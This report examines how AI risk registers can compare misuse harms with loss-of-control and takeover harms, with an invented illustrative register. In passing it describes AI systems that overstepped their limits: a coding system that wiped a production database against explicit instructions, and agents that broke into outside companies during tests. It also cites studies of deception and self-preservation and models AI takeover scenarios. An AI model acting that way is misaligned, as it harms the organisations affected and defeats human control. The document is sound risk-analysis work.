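# Comparing loss-of-control and misuse harms in one AI risk register

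## What a risk register compares, and why these two harms fit it badly

A risk register is a table that lists each risk with its likelihood, severity, safeguards and owner, the person or office answerable for it. Organisations use it to decide which risks get attention first. AI developers and governments now draw up registers for the dangers of advanced AI, and two kinds of harm in them are hard to compare. Misuse harms are those that people cause with the help of AI, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Loss-of-control harms follow when AI systems escape human control, at worst by taking power from people altogether.

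The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists prioritizing among diverse risks as a key challenge for policymakers. It also reports a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of newer risks, though a register still has to include an entry for both.

### Likelihood, severity and priority

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a widely applicable template that gives each risk one row. The row starts with a short scenario describing what goes wrong, through which weakness, and with what result. In the paper's example, building work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable, a data centre loses its connection and the finance systems go down. The row then lists the scenario's estimated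 probability, its impact, an "exposure" rating that combines the two, the planned response and its cost, the owner, and the current status.

Another column gives each entry's priority relative to the others, as a rank or as a band such as high, moderate or low. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) ties priority to the effect a risk could have on the organisation's objectives. Two rows with the same exposure can therefore have different priorities.

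Senior managers also use registers to allocate money and staff. Each department keeps its own, and someone at the top merges them, puts the entries on a common scale and gives the managers a short list of the most significant risks. Putting the entries on a common scale takes the most care. A severed cable and a stolen customer database look quite different, but a company can express both in dollars and lost working hours without distorting either much.

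AI risks are harder to compare. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that these risks range from the economic damage of cyberattacks to mass injury, eroded trust and violated rights, which "may seem incommensurable" when someone tries to add them up. The general standards they review call for comparable scales but do not require a single number, and include a warning that a numerical score can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

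A simpler mistake is to compare rows that assume different safeguards. A row can describe the risk with no safeguards, the risk as it stands today, or the risk that would remain after further measures. Quinn and colleagues mostly mean the risk as it stands. If one team rates engineered disease with filters and monitoring in place, and another rates takeover as though nobody were trying to prevent it, the two ratings aren't comparable, and no ranking method can fix that.

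### Misuse, loss of control, takeover and existential outcomes

Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of an AI system. The person may be a criminal, a terrorist or an official, but must want the harm, or at least the act that produces it.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Definitions vary a good deal, mostly in how hard it must be to regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the two definitions with the broadest consensus. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The playbook applies both definitions to a real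 case in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case arguably meets the Code's definition, but it does not meet the Report's because people regained control easily.

The 2026 edition keeps the stricter definition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible" (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). By contrast, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which covers detecting such events from public sources, notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. A register needs the broader definition because it should also include small, recoverable failures, but it then needs a separate name for the extreme cases.

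AI takeover here means that AI systems permanently hold the power that people held, whether or not people survive. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses "takeover" for a sudden version, in which one system rapidly becomes far more capable than any human and acts on its own aims. Chin separately treats a gradual version, in which AI displaces human labour step by step until people have lost their autonomy. Either could end in takeover as defined here. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could also lose control without an AI gaining it, if AI caused so much disruption that people could no longer steer events and nothing else did.

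An existential outcome is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This is much narrower than a catastrophe, which Chin defines as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order (statutes set their own thresholds). An engineered disease that killed five million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential outcome. If the disease killed everyone, the outcome would be existential even though no AI had been out of control. An existential outcome therefore doesn't require an AI takeover, which matters for any rule that gives existential outcomes special treatment.

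### Why the comparison is hard

Chin looked for a historical precedent for each type of catastrophe. For biological attack, there are the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. For cyberattack, there is Stuxnet, the malicious program that reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of action at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. AI played no part in the first and probably none in the second, but both are real attacks carried out by people, so an analyst can start from attacks like these and ask how much AI would add. The closest precedent Chin found for sudden takeover was the Chilean coup of 1973, in which a powerful group with its own aims planned in secret and quickly overturned an established order. As Chin acknowledges, humans carried out the whole coup, so it is only an analogy for an AI takeover and can't be used to compute a rate.

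Misuse and loss of control do differ in how much past evidence they have, but the difference is less clear-cut than it looks. Five deaths from an attack by post are weak evidence for estimating the risk of a pandemic that kills millions. Loss of control has also already happened in milder forms, from the wiped database to the cases in 2026 when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside companies during tests. For both harms, most recorded events are small, records become scarcer as events get larger, and there is no record of an AI takeover.

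This affects which risks enter the register. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which offers a framework for governing AI agents, suggests that organisations keep only risks supported by academic research or industry case studies. That rule is sensible for everyday failures. But there are no industry case studies of AI takeover, so it can be included only on the basis of academic research, and a company that read the rule as requiring case studies would leave it out.

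The second difficulty is that takeover has no typical severity. It may kill everyone or nobody. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that even when control cannot be regained, the result will not always be extinction. It could be a dystopia or a world in which people no longer count for anything. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged only 12 concrete enough to price. The costs ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and about half rested on the team's own rough calculations. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction, a share the team thinks may be inflated because extinction is unusually easy to put a figure on. They left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide anything, because they considered it too uncertain.

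A pandemic also has a wide range of outcomes, but they differ in degree, so planners can still use an average death toll to help decide how many hospital beds to provide. But the average of "everyone" and "no one" describes neither outcome. Survey designers face the same problem when they build a severity scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a scale from 1 to 5. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as irreversible authoritarian rule. They concede that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Because the scale has no higher level, a disaster that kills just over a million people gets the same rating as human extinction.

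The probabilities are also hard to compare because they rest on different kinds of evidence. The experts in that survey put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and at 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure. Saeri and colleagues say that both figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Experts can base their beliefs about cyberattacks on a long record of actual attacks, while their beliefs about takeover rest on theory and laboratory tests.

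In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate unaided. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence, and they say explicitly that it is not a probability, so it cannot go in the likelihood column. None of the studies scored high on external validity, which is confidence that a test result would hold in real use. External validity may never be high for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers will not run realistic experiments on them. The systems covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review already lags behind current ones.

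Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control may continue to look less well evidenced than risks with a simpler chain of causes, even where the danger is comparable. A register that marks entries down for weak evidence will therefore tend to rank takeover low, partly for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. Ignoring the quality of evidence seems unsatisfactory too, because the register would then present guesses and measurements in the same way.

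The last difficulty is that one event can be both misuse and loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios as ranging from accidental to intentional, including the deliberate release of a highly autonomous system, which is misuse that leads to loss of control. Loss of control can also cause harm by the same means as misuse. Two of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced end in an engineered pandemic, and in Chin's example of takeover, the AI makes biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, which broadly sorts the potential harms of AI into "loss of control" and "misuse". A case like this would fit under either heading, so whoever keeps the register may count it twice or leave it to the other team.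 Safeguards overlap too, so money spent on one row can lower the risk in another.

### Four methods and an invented register

Risk assessors can handle these two harms in four main ways. The first converts every harm into expected deaths or dollars by multiplying the probability of an event in a year by the damage it would do. The second, multi-attribute scoring, rates each event on several dimensions, such as deaths, cost and reversibility, and combines the weighted ratings into one severity score. The third, lexical priority, compares existential outcomes first and considers other harms only to break ties. The fourth puts misuse and loss of control in parallel registers, each with its own thresholds, and doesn't rank risks across them.

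Arguments about these methods are hard to settle unless people apply them to the same entries, so the illustrative register below provides five. All of its numbers are invented and should not be quoted as estimates. They serve only to show how the methods differ.

| Entry | Event | Kind | Likelihood per year | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | AI-assisted ransomware wave | Misuse | 50% | 50 | $5 billion |
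| E2 | AI-assisted pandemic | Misuse | 0.5% | 5 million | $5 trillion |
| E3 | AI takeover that kills everyone | Loss of control (takeover) | 0.01% | 8 billion | The whole world economy (over $100 trillion) |
| E4 | Permanent AI takeover without deaths | Loss of control (takeover) | 0.01% | 0 | $50 billion |
| E5 | An AI agent breaks out of a test and enters several companies before staff contain it | Loss of control | 90% | 0 | $10 million |

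Likelihood is the chance that the event happens at least once in a year, with today's safeguards in place. Deaths and losses are for a single event. Ransomware, in E1, is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the 50 deaths are from causes such as hospitals being unable to treat patients in time. The table omits the safeguards and owner columns because the methods differ in how they use likelihood and severity.

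The register gives takeover two rows, E3 and E4, because no single severity figure would describe it. Both rows have the same likelihood, so any method that distinguishes them does so by severity alone. The dollar figure for E3 is a convention. The register uses a floor of $100 trillion, whereas the scale that Stix and colleagues built runs up to $550 trillion. In E4, people survive and the economy keeps running under new control. The $50 billion figure covers disruption during the changeover, but the table has no column for people's permanent loss of the power to decide their own future.

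## Converting both harms to expected deaths or dollars

The first of the four methods ranks every row of a register by its expected deaths or dollars. Researchers have estimated the expected losses from cyberattacks in dollars. They have also put dollar values on some loss-of-control outcomes, including extinction, but not on the one in which people survive without holding any power.

### The case for a single unit

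A company has limited money and staff, so spending more on one danger leaves less for the others. Supporters of a single unit argue that the company makes this trade-off anyway and should do so openly. In the illustrative register, a safeguard that halved the likelihood of the pandemic (E2) would prevent 12,500 expected deaths a year, while one that halved the likelihood of the ransomware wave (E1) would prevent 12.5. Anyone who disagrees with putting E2 first can point to the probability or death toll they think is wrong. An auditor can also check whether the company changed a figure after seeing the result, which is much harder when the company rates risks only as "high" or "moderate".

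Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make a related case for risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Other industries already use them. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a member of the public, the UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a threshold might be that a system must not increase the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

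Koessler and her co-authors expect such limits to help companies spend safety resources consistently across risks. A company that has set its limit in advance also can't easily decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Because the limit concerns harm and doesn't prescribe safeguards, the company can switch to better ones as they appear.

Even so, Koessler and colleagues would not let a risk estimate alone decide whether a company releases a model. They call such estimates "still highly unreliable", and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low ones. A model's capabilities are easier to measure, so they recommend that companies set risk thresholds first and use them to help choose capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a company might decide how much yearly cyber damage it would accept, then work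 out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that limit. In practice, the company would mostly monitor whether its models had reached that level of capability. It could still consider the risk estimate when deciding on a release, and Koessler and colleagues would give the estimate more weight if such estimates became more reliable.

To rank misuse against loss of control, an assessor needs estimates of both in the same unit. Risk thresholds alone don't make two harms comparable. The aviation limit applies per flight-hour and the nuclear limit per plant per year, so ranking an aircraft against a reactor would require a further conversion.

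### From an attack scenario to a number

Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the estimation of a misuse risk into six steps, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, summarise and apply:

1. Define scenarios by attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Build a model of how each attack leads to harm.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the harm to expect without AI.
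4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that track the relevant AI ability.
5. Use the indicators to estimate how much AI adds to the risk.
6. Combine the scenarios into an overall estimate.

Where data are missing, Murray and colleagues rely on Delphi studies, in which experts give estimates, see how others answered and revise their own. They also use language models to simulate additional experts. They then run the calculation many times with values drawn from the estimated ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation), which produces a spread of possible harms rather than a single figure.

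Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimated the attacker's chance of success at each stage, from getting into a network to collecting the ransom. The attacker has to pass every stage, so the chances multiply. In their profile for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, the attacker has at least an even chance at each stage, but only about 8% of attempts succeed overall. This was their only scenario for which a panel of human experts estimated how much AI would help.

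Because the estimates for each stage are multiplied, AI that makes one stage much easier may barely change the total if another stage remains very hard. A high test score on one skill is therefore weak evidence about expected harm until someone has estimated the other stages.

### What the cyber estimate found

Anterola and colleagues wanted minimum thresholds that would apply to every developer, since each company now writes its own and outsiders struggle to compare them. For misuse they started from expected harm. For each type of attack, the yearly harm is:

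number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is total harm with AI minus total harm without it. Subtracting the baseline matters because criminals would cause most of today's cyber damage even without AI.

For the baseline, Anterola and colleagues used an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Reported losses are much smaller. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from phishing to strategic attacks on a whole country.

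In the example of ransomware against large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. Under the risk model's assumptions, AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and 60% of these succeed, which adds $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten tries.

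Across all ten types, a model at that level would add $67.9 billion in harm a year if anyone could use it through a public service. Anterola and colleagues multiply this figure by an exposure factor to estimate the harm from other forms of release. Publishing the model's weights (the trained numbers that anyone could copy and run) has a factor of 2, compared with 1 for public access, because users could remove the safety measures. This raises the harm to $135.8 billion. Filters on a public service reduce the harm to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers reduces it to $320 million. The factor for vetted access varies a hundredfold between types of attacker, because a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate customer much more easily than a petty criminal can.

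They also worked backwards from a limit on harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, or about 0.7% for a limit of $500 million. The $1 billion figure comes from a California law, which applies it to single incidents. The developer would therefore have to show that vetting, monitoring and security together kept out nearly all the use that leads to harm, not just that it had a policy of vetting customers.

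This is a useful way to frame the question, but the numbers deserve little confidence. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as illustrative. They chose the ten baseline entries to add up to $500 billion, and no audit supports the exposure factors. If the true baseline is at one end of the confidence interval, the 1.5% target becomes about 7%, and at the other end it becomes about 0.7%. Their two methods of estimating the chance that a network attack succeeds also differ sevenfold. The simulated attack gives 60%, while multiplying the probabilities for Barrett and colleagues' stages gives about 8%.

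The estimate also depends surprisingly little on the model's capability. For a model that never completed the simulated attack, the added harm would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The calculation omits AI's help to defenders, which is greatest against those same crimes. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from common crime, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about the harm from public access, which exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of baselines.

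Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards is a model completing the whole simulated attack, under fixed test conditions, often enough to rule out a true success rate of zero. The trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figure. This is close to Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to use the harm estimate to explain why an ability matters and the ability itself to trigger safeguards.

### Where expected harm ran out of evidence

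The same formula applies to biological attacks, but Anterola and colleagues stopped before reaching a number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no one can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people a modern one would kill. A wrong estimate for engineered disease could therefore stand indefinitely, whereas crime records will eventually contradict a wrong estimate for phishing.

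Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, but an attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the disease. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the laboratory work succeeds once in a thousand attempts. AI that made planning certain to succeed would double the overall chance of success, but only to at most one in a thousand. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because attackers may have several ways to complete a stage, and AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation are making some of the practical stages easier.

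The evidence on complete attacks is thin and mixed. A 2024 exercise by RAND, a US research organisation, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without language models. In later trials at Anthropic, protocols that people wrote with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without Anthropic's models. The ratio was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5's successor was slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and the published results had no confidence intervals.

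Anterola and colleagues abandoned expected harm as a measure for automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. They judged that nobody can yet model how such research would lead to damage, because nothing like it has happened before. Instead they proposed a limit on speed, which a developer crosses if a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times its past trend for at least three months. They calculated that progress up to Mythos Preview ran at about 2.7 times the trend, below the limit.

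Of their three categories, automated AI research is the most closely connected to loss of control, since faster progress could produce systems that people understand less well. They propose to measure cyber risk in dollars and biological risk in deaths, but automated research by its speed, which is not a measure of harm. An assessor could convert deaths to dollars, but no accepted rate converts speed of progress into either. A company that ranked its risks by the expected harm it could calculate would put cyberattacks first simply because they are the only entry with a number.

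### Loss of control on a dollar scale

In the playbook, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, priced the outcomes of 12 loss-of-control scenarios without estimating how likely the scenarios were. They based some prices on historical events and others on figures such as the cost of lost electricity. For a network of automated companies that people have to shut down, they assumed a 15% fall in world output, as in the first three years of the Great Depression, or $16.7 trillion. For an AI system that locks staff out of hospitals and ports, they scaled up the damage from two hurricanes to cover the whole United States, which gave a range of $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. The least costly scenario is an AI system that steals "billions of dollars", which they priced at $3 billion, although a note in their main text gives $30 billion as the lowest value.

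Each of the four extinction scenarios costs $543.5 trillion. This is the average of $487 trillion, which is all the wealth in the world, and $600 trillion, which the legal scholar Richard Posner calculated in 2004 by valuing each life at $50,000.

Posner's figure is a value of a statistical life, which economists usually derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of more than $10 million to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost, far more than Posner's. At $10 million each, eight billion lives would be worth $80,000 trillion, over 160 times the world's total wealth. The method was designed for small risks to a few people, so the resulting price probably means little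 when everyone dies.

The dollar value assigned to a life can even reverse a ranking. Stix and colleagues price one engineered pandemic at $14.4 trillion, using estimates of what COVID-19 cost the economy. For a deadlier one, which kills 2 to 2.8 billion people, they multiply deaths by $50,000 and get about $120 trillion. If they had used $10 million per life and kept their extinction figure the same, the deadlier pandemic would have cost at least $20,000 trillion, far more than human extinction. An assessor who puts lost output, lost wealth and lost lives in one column is comparing different quantities, even though all are in dollars.

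A dollar figure also doesn't show how long a loss lasts. Stix and colleagues plot each scenario by severity and by persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), but they use the same dollar figure for both. They convert it to a score from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. E4, the permanent takeover without deaths, would score 73 for persistence because its changeover costs $50 billion. That would place it among events that people can eventually contain, although by definition nobody can reverse it. The scores also can't be used to calculate expected harm, because extinction, at 100, scores only about a tenth higher than the COVID-sized pandemic but costs 38 times as much.

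Stix and colleagues' treatment of disempowerment has a similar gap. They left out disempowerment itself, but two of their four extinction scenarios come from works by Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith about the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, and Carlsmith describes extinction as one way to bring it about. Stix and colleagues priced both scenarios as extinction. They acknowledge that economic impact may be an imperfect proxy and suggest measures of health or wellbeing as alternatives.

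### The illustrative register in deaths and dollars

The five invented entries show how much the comparison depends on the unit. The table gives each entry's yearly likelihood multiplied by its deaths and by its direct economic loss. The last two columns add a value for each life lost to the direct loss.

| Entry | Expected deaths per year | Expected direct loss per year | With $50,000 per life | With $10 million per life |
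|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: ransomware wave | 25 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.75 billion |
| E2: pandemic | 25,000 | $25 billion | $26.25 billion | $275 billion |
| E3: takeover that kills everyone | 800,000 | $10 billion | $50 billion | $8.01 trillion |
| E4: takeover without deaths | 0 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| E5: contained breakout | 0 | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |

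The takeover that kills everyone ranks first by expected deaths, with 32 times as many as the pandemic. It would lose that rank if its likelihood were below about 1 in 320,000 a year, a factor of 32 below the estimate used here. Published takeover probabilities vary by more than that factor.

In direct dollars, the pandemic ranks first and the takeover second. This is odd, since the takeover destroys the whole economy, but the register values the economy at only $100 trillion, roughly one year's output. At Stix and colleagues' price for extinction, the takeover's expected loss would be about $54 billion and it would rank first. It would also rank first if the assessor kept the register's convention but valued each life at more than about $19,400. The order of these two rows therefore reflects an accounting choice more than what is known about pandemics or AI.

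E4 ties for last in expected deaths, at zero, with a breakout that staff contain, and ranks last in dollars, at $5 million against $9 million for that breakout. Raising the dollar value of a life wouldn't change E4's total, since nobody dies. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the cost of the changeover. An assessor who sent this ranking to senior managers would be telling them that a break-in at a few companies deserves more attention than the permanent end of human self-government.

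### Whether one large disaster is worse than many small ones

A certain loss of 100 lives and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000 have the same expected deaths, but many safety regulators don't treat them as equal. The UK nuclear limits apply to one person's risk from one plant. In the illustrative register, the takeover in E3 gives each person a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, which is at the regulator's threshold for unacceptable risk. Each person would face the same risk if one in 10,000 people died every year in separate accidents. A limit on individual risk can't distinguish these two cases, although only the takeover would kill everyone.

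Frequency-number curves show the difference. An analyst plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes. A regulator draws a line that the curve should stay below. If the line allows accidents with ten times as many deaths to happen one-tenth as often, it weights each death equally. A steeper line counts large accidents more than proportionally. Dutch guidance for hazardous industrial sites, for example, has allowed an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with at least 100 deaths only once in 10 million years, a hundredfold drop in frequency for a tenfold rise in deaths.

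An assessor can build the same preference into a score by multiplying likelihood by the square of the deaths. In the illustrative register, the takeover that kills everyone would then score about 51,000 times as high as the pandemic, up from 32 times. The pandemic would score 100 million times as high as the ransomware wave, and E4 and E5 would still score zero.

There are good reasons to give a large disaster extra weight, since it can overwhelm hospitals, break up communities and kill the people who would have organised the recovery. But each death is as great a loss to the victim whether or not others die too, and a steep line can draw money away from measures that would save more lives. Squaring the deaths for an event as large as human extinction also goes far beyond what regulators had in mind. If the Dutch line continued to eight billion deaths, it would allow extinction about once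 in 60 billion trillion years, and no evidence could show that this limit had been met. For events of very different sizes, it seems better to use plain expected deaths and show the size of the largest event beside them.

### Valuing disempowerment and future generations

The most direct way to fix the treatment of E4 is to use a death-equivalent, a fraction of a death that represents each person's loss when people permanently lose power. Health economists similarly count a year of serious illness as a fraction of a year of life lost. E4 affects eight billion people at a likelihood of 0.01% a year, so a weight of one, which counts each person's loss as a full death, would give it 800,000 expected death-equivalents a year, equal to E3.

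Much smaller weights would change the ranking. E4 ties with the pandemic in E2 if 32 disempowered people count as one death, and with the ransomware wave in E1 if 32,000 do. One way to choose a weight is to ask what risk of death people would accept to avoid the outcome. Someone who would accept a 1-in-32 chance of dying immediately rather than live under permanent AI rule would rank E4 equal to E2.

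Critics can fairly object that such answers would be close to meaningless. People have risked their lives for self-government, but many others live under rulers they can't remove and wouldn't take that risk. The weight also depends on what the new rulers do. Living comfortably without political power might deserve a tiny weight, while living under a cruel regime that no one could ever end might deserve a weight above one, which would count E4 as worse than extinction. People also hold self-government collectively, so adding up individual losses may miss part of what they value.

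These objections count against a precise weight, but leaving disempowerment out gives it a weight of zero, which is harder to defend than almost any alternative. An assessor who can't settle on a number can still publish the two weights at which E4 changes places with E1 and E2 in the ranking. Managers then only have to decide whether 32 people permanently losing power matters as much as one death, and whether 32,000 people losing it does, which is much easier than finding the right weight.

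A larger problem is that expected deaths leave out future generations who would never be born. If extinction also counts as the loss of ten future generations of eight billion people each, E3 rises from 800,000 to 8.8 million expected lives lost a year. The pandemic in E2 hardly changes, because the survivors can have children. E4 also rises, because every later generation would live without power, and it would equal the pandemic if 350 people living without power counted as about one death. Posner's $600 trillion may already include some future people, since at $50,000 per life it represents 12 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

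Economists usually limit the influence of the far future by discounting, or counting later gains and losses for less than present ones. At 3% a year, all the world's future output is worth about 33 times one year's. Extinction would then cost about $3,300 trillion, and E3's expected loss would be $330 billion a year, well above the pandemic's $25 billion. At 1%, E3's expected loss would be $1 trillion a year. Discounting is easier to defend for money, which people can invest, than for lives. At 3%, a death a century from now would count for about one-nineteenth as much as a death today.

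Without a discount, it is hard to justify stopping the count at ten generations. If the assessor counts 10,000 generations, E3 outranks the pandemic unless its likelihood is below about 1 in 3 billion a year. No one can estimate the likelihood of takeover that precisely, so in practice extinction would rank first regardless of the evidence, much as it would under lexical priority.

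## Scoring severity on several dimensions

Expected deaths and dollars both put E4, the permanent takeover without deaths, at or near the bottom of the illustrative register. Multi-attribute scoring can correct this because the assessor also rates each event on dimensions such as political control, damage to institutions and reversibility.

There is a strong case for scoring severity on several dimensions, because some things people care about, such as being able to remove their rulers, have no market price. A panel that cannot agree on a dollar figure for permanent authoritarian rule may still agree that it is far worse than a bank failure and comparable to events that kill millions. Separate ratings also show why an entry ranks where it does. A manager can see that the pandemic scores high for deaths and E4 scores high for lost control, and can challenge the weights without redoing the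 estimates.

### Attributes, value functions and weights

Keeney and Raiffa set out the standard theory in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a textbook on choices between conflicting goals. The assessor first picks the attributes, which are the dimensions to measure. A value function then turns the amount of harm on each attribute into points, for example from 0 for no deaths to 5 for the worst case. The function doesn't have to be a straight line. Finally, the assessor adds the points, using weights that sum to one:

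severity = w₁ × points for deaths + w₂ × points for economic loss + w₃ × points for lost control

Assessors can't weigh deaths against money until they know how many deaths and how much money are being compared. Analysts therefore use swing weights, which compare the full range of one attribute with the full range of another. The assessor imagines an event that does no harm and picks the attribute they would least like to see go from best to worst. That swing gets 100 points, and the assessor rates the others against it. If the death of everyone gets 100, the permanent loss of all human control 80 and the destruction of the economy 20, dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the scale for deaths stopped at 1,000, its weight would have to fall sharply because the scale would cover a smaller range of harm, not because each death would matter less.

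A weighted sum is valid only if the attributes are preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-offs a person would make between some of them don't depend on the levels of the others. Someone who would accept $1 trillion in damage to prevent a given loss of control should accept the same trade whether the event kills nobody or a million people. Independence is plausible for most events, but it fails for extinction. Once everyone is dead, nobody is left to hold power or spend money, so the trade no longer matters, but a weighted sum still adds points for both the economic damage and the loss of control.

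Keeney and Raiffa also distinguish value functions, which rank outcomes that are certain, from utility functions, which people need when outcomes are uncertain. A value function is enough to show that one event is worse than another. Multiplying severity by probability requires scores with a stronger property. If one event scores twice as high as another, the assessor must be indifferent between a given chance of the first and double that chance of the second. Scores from 1 to 5 rarely have that property.

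### A six-level scale with equivalents

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrowed a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Assessors describe how a model's abilities could lead to harm, break each scenario into steps and estimate how likely each step is. They then give the scenario a likelihood level and one of six harm levels, which have equivalents for several kinds of harm:

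| Harm level | Deaths | Damage | Social disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | Large protests that disrupt the economy |
| 2: tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | Riots and violence in several cities |
| 3: severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | Widespread rioting or martial law |
| 4: devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | Severe destabilisation of several states |
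| 5: extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | Breakdown of order and government in dozens of countries |
| 6: globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | Widespread collapse of civilisation |

Wisakanto and colleagues set the thresholds for deaths by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, 34 and 55, and rounding. The steps therefore widen from about twentyfold at the bottom to 144-fold at the top. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this widening to reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society. They then converted the death thresholds into thresholds for the other harms.

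Most of the dollar figures imply $10 million per death. At that rate, 40,000 deaths would equal $400 billion, so the $40 billion at level 4 is probably a misprint. The top level doesn't follow the rate either, since 500 million deaths would equal $5,000 trillion, about ten times the world's total wealth.

The scale has no row for loss of human control. The two closest entries are both at level 6. The economic damage row lists "near-total value capture by AI", and a separate list of examples includes a system that helps to "robustly disempower humanity". An assessor who followed the list of examples would put E4 at level 6. An assessor who considered only E4's $50 billion in damage would put it at level 4, or at level 3 if the level 4 threshold should be $400 billion.

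Wisakanto and colleagues combine harm and likelihood with a lookup table that gives each pair of levels a risk level from 0 to 9. Each likelihood level except the lowest spans a factor of ten. If the assessor uses the highest harm level that each entry reaches, both takeovers get a risk level of 8, the pandemic 7, the ransomware wave 5 and the contained breakout 4.

This order is sensible, but part of it depends on how a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 is classified. That value lies exactly between two bands, and in the lower one both takeovers would drop to level 7 and tie with the pandemic. Scenarios at the same risk level can also differ widely in expected deaths. If each scenario is at the bottom of its bands, those at level 7 range from 70 to 5,000.

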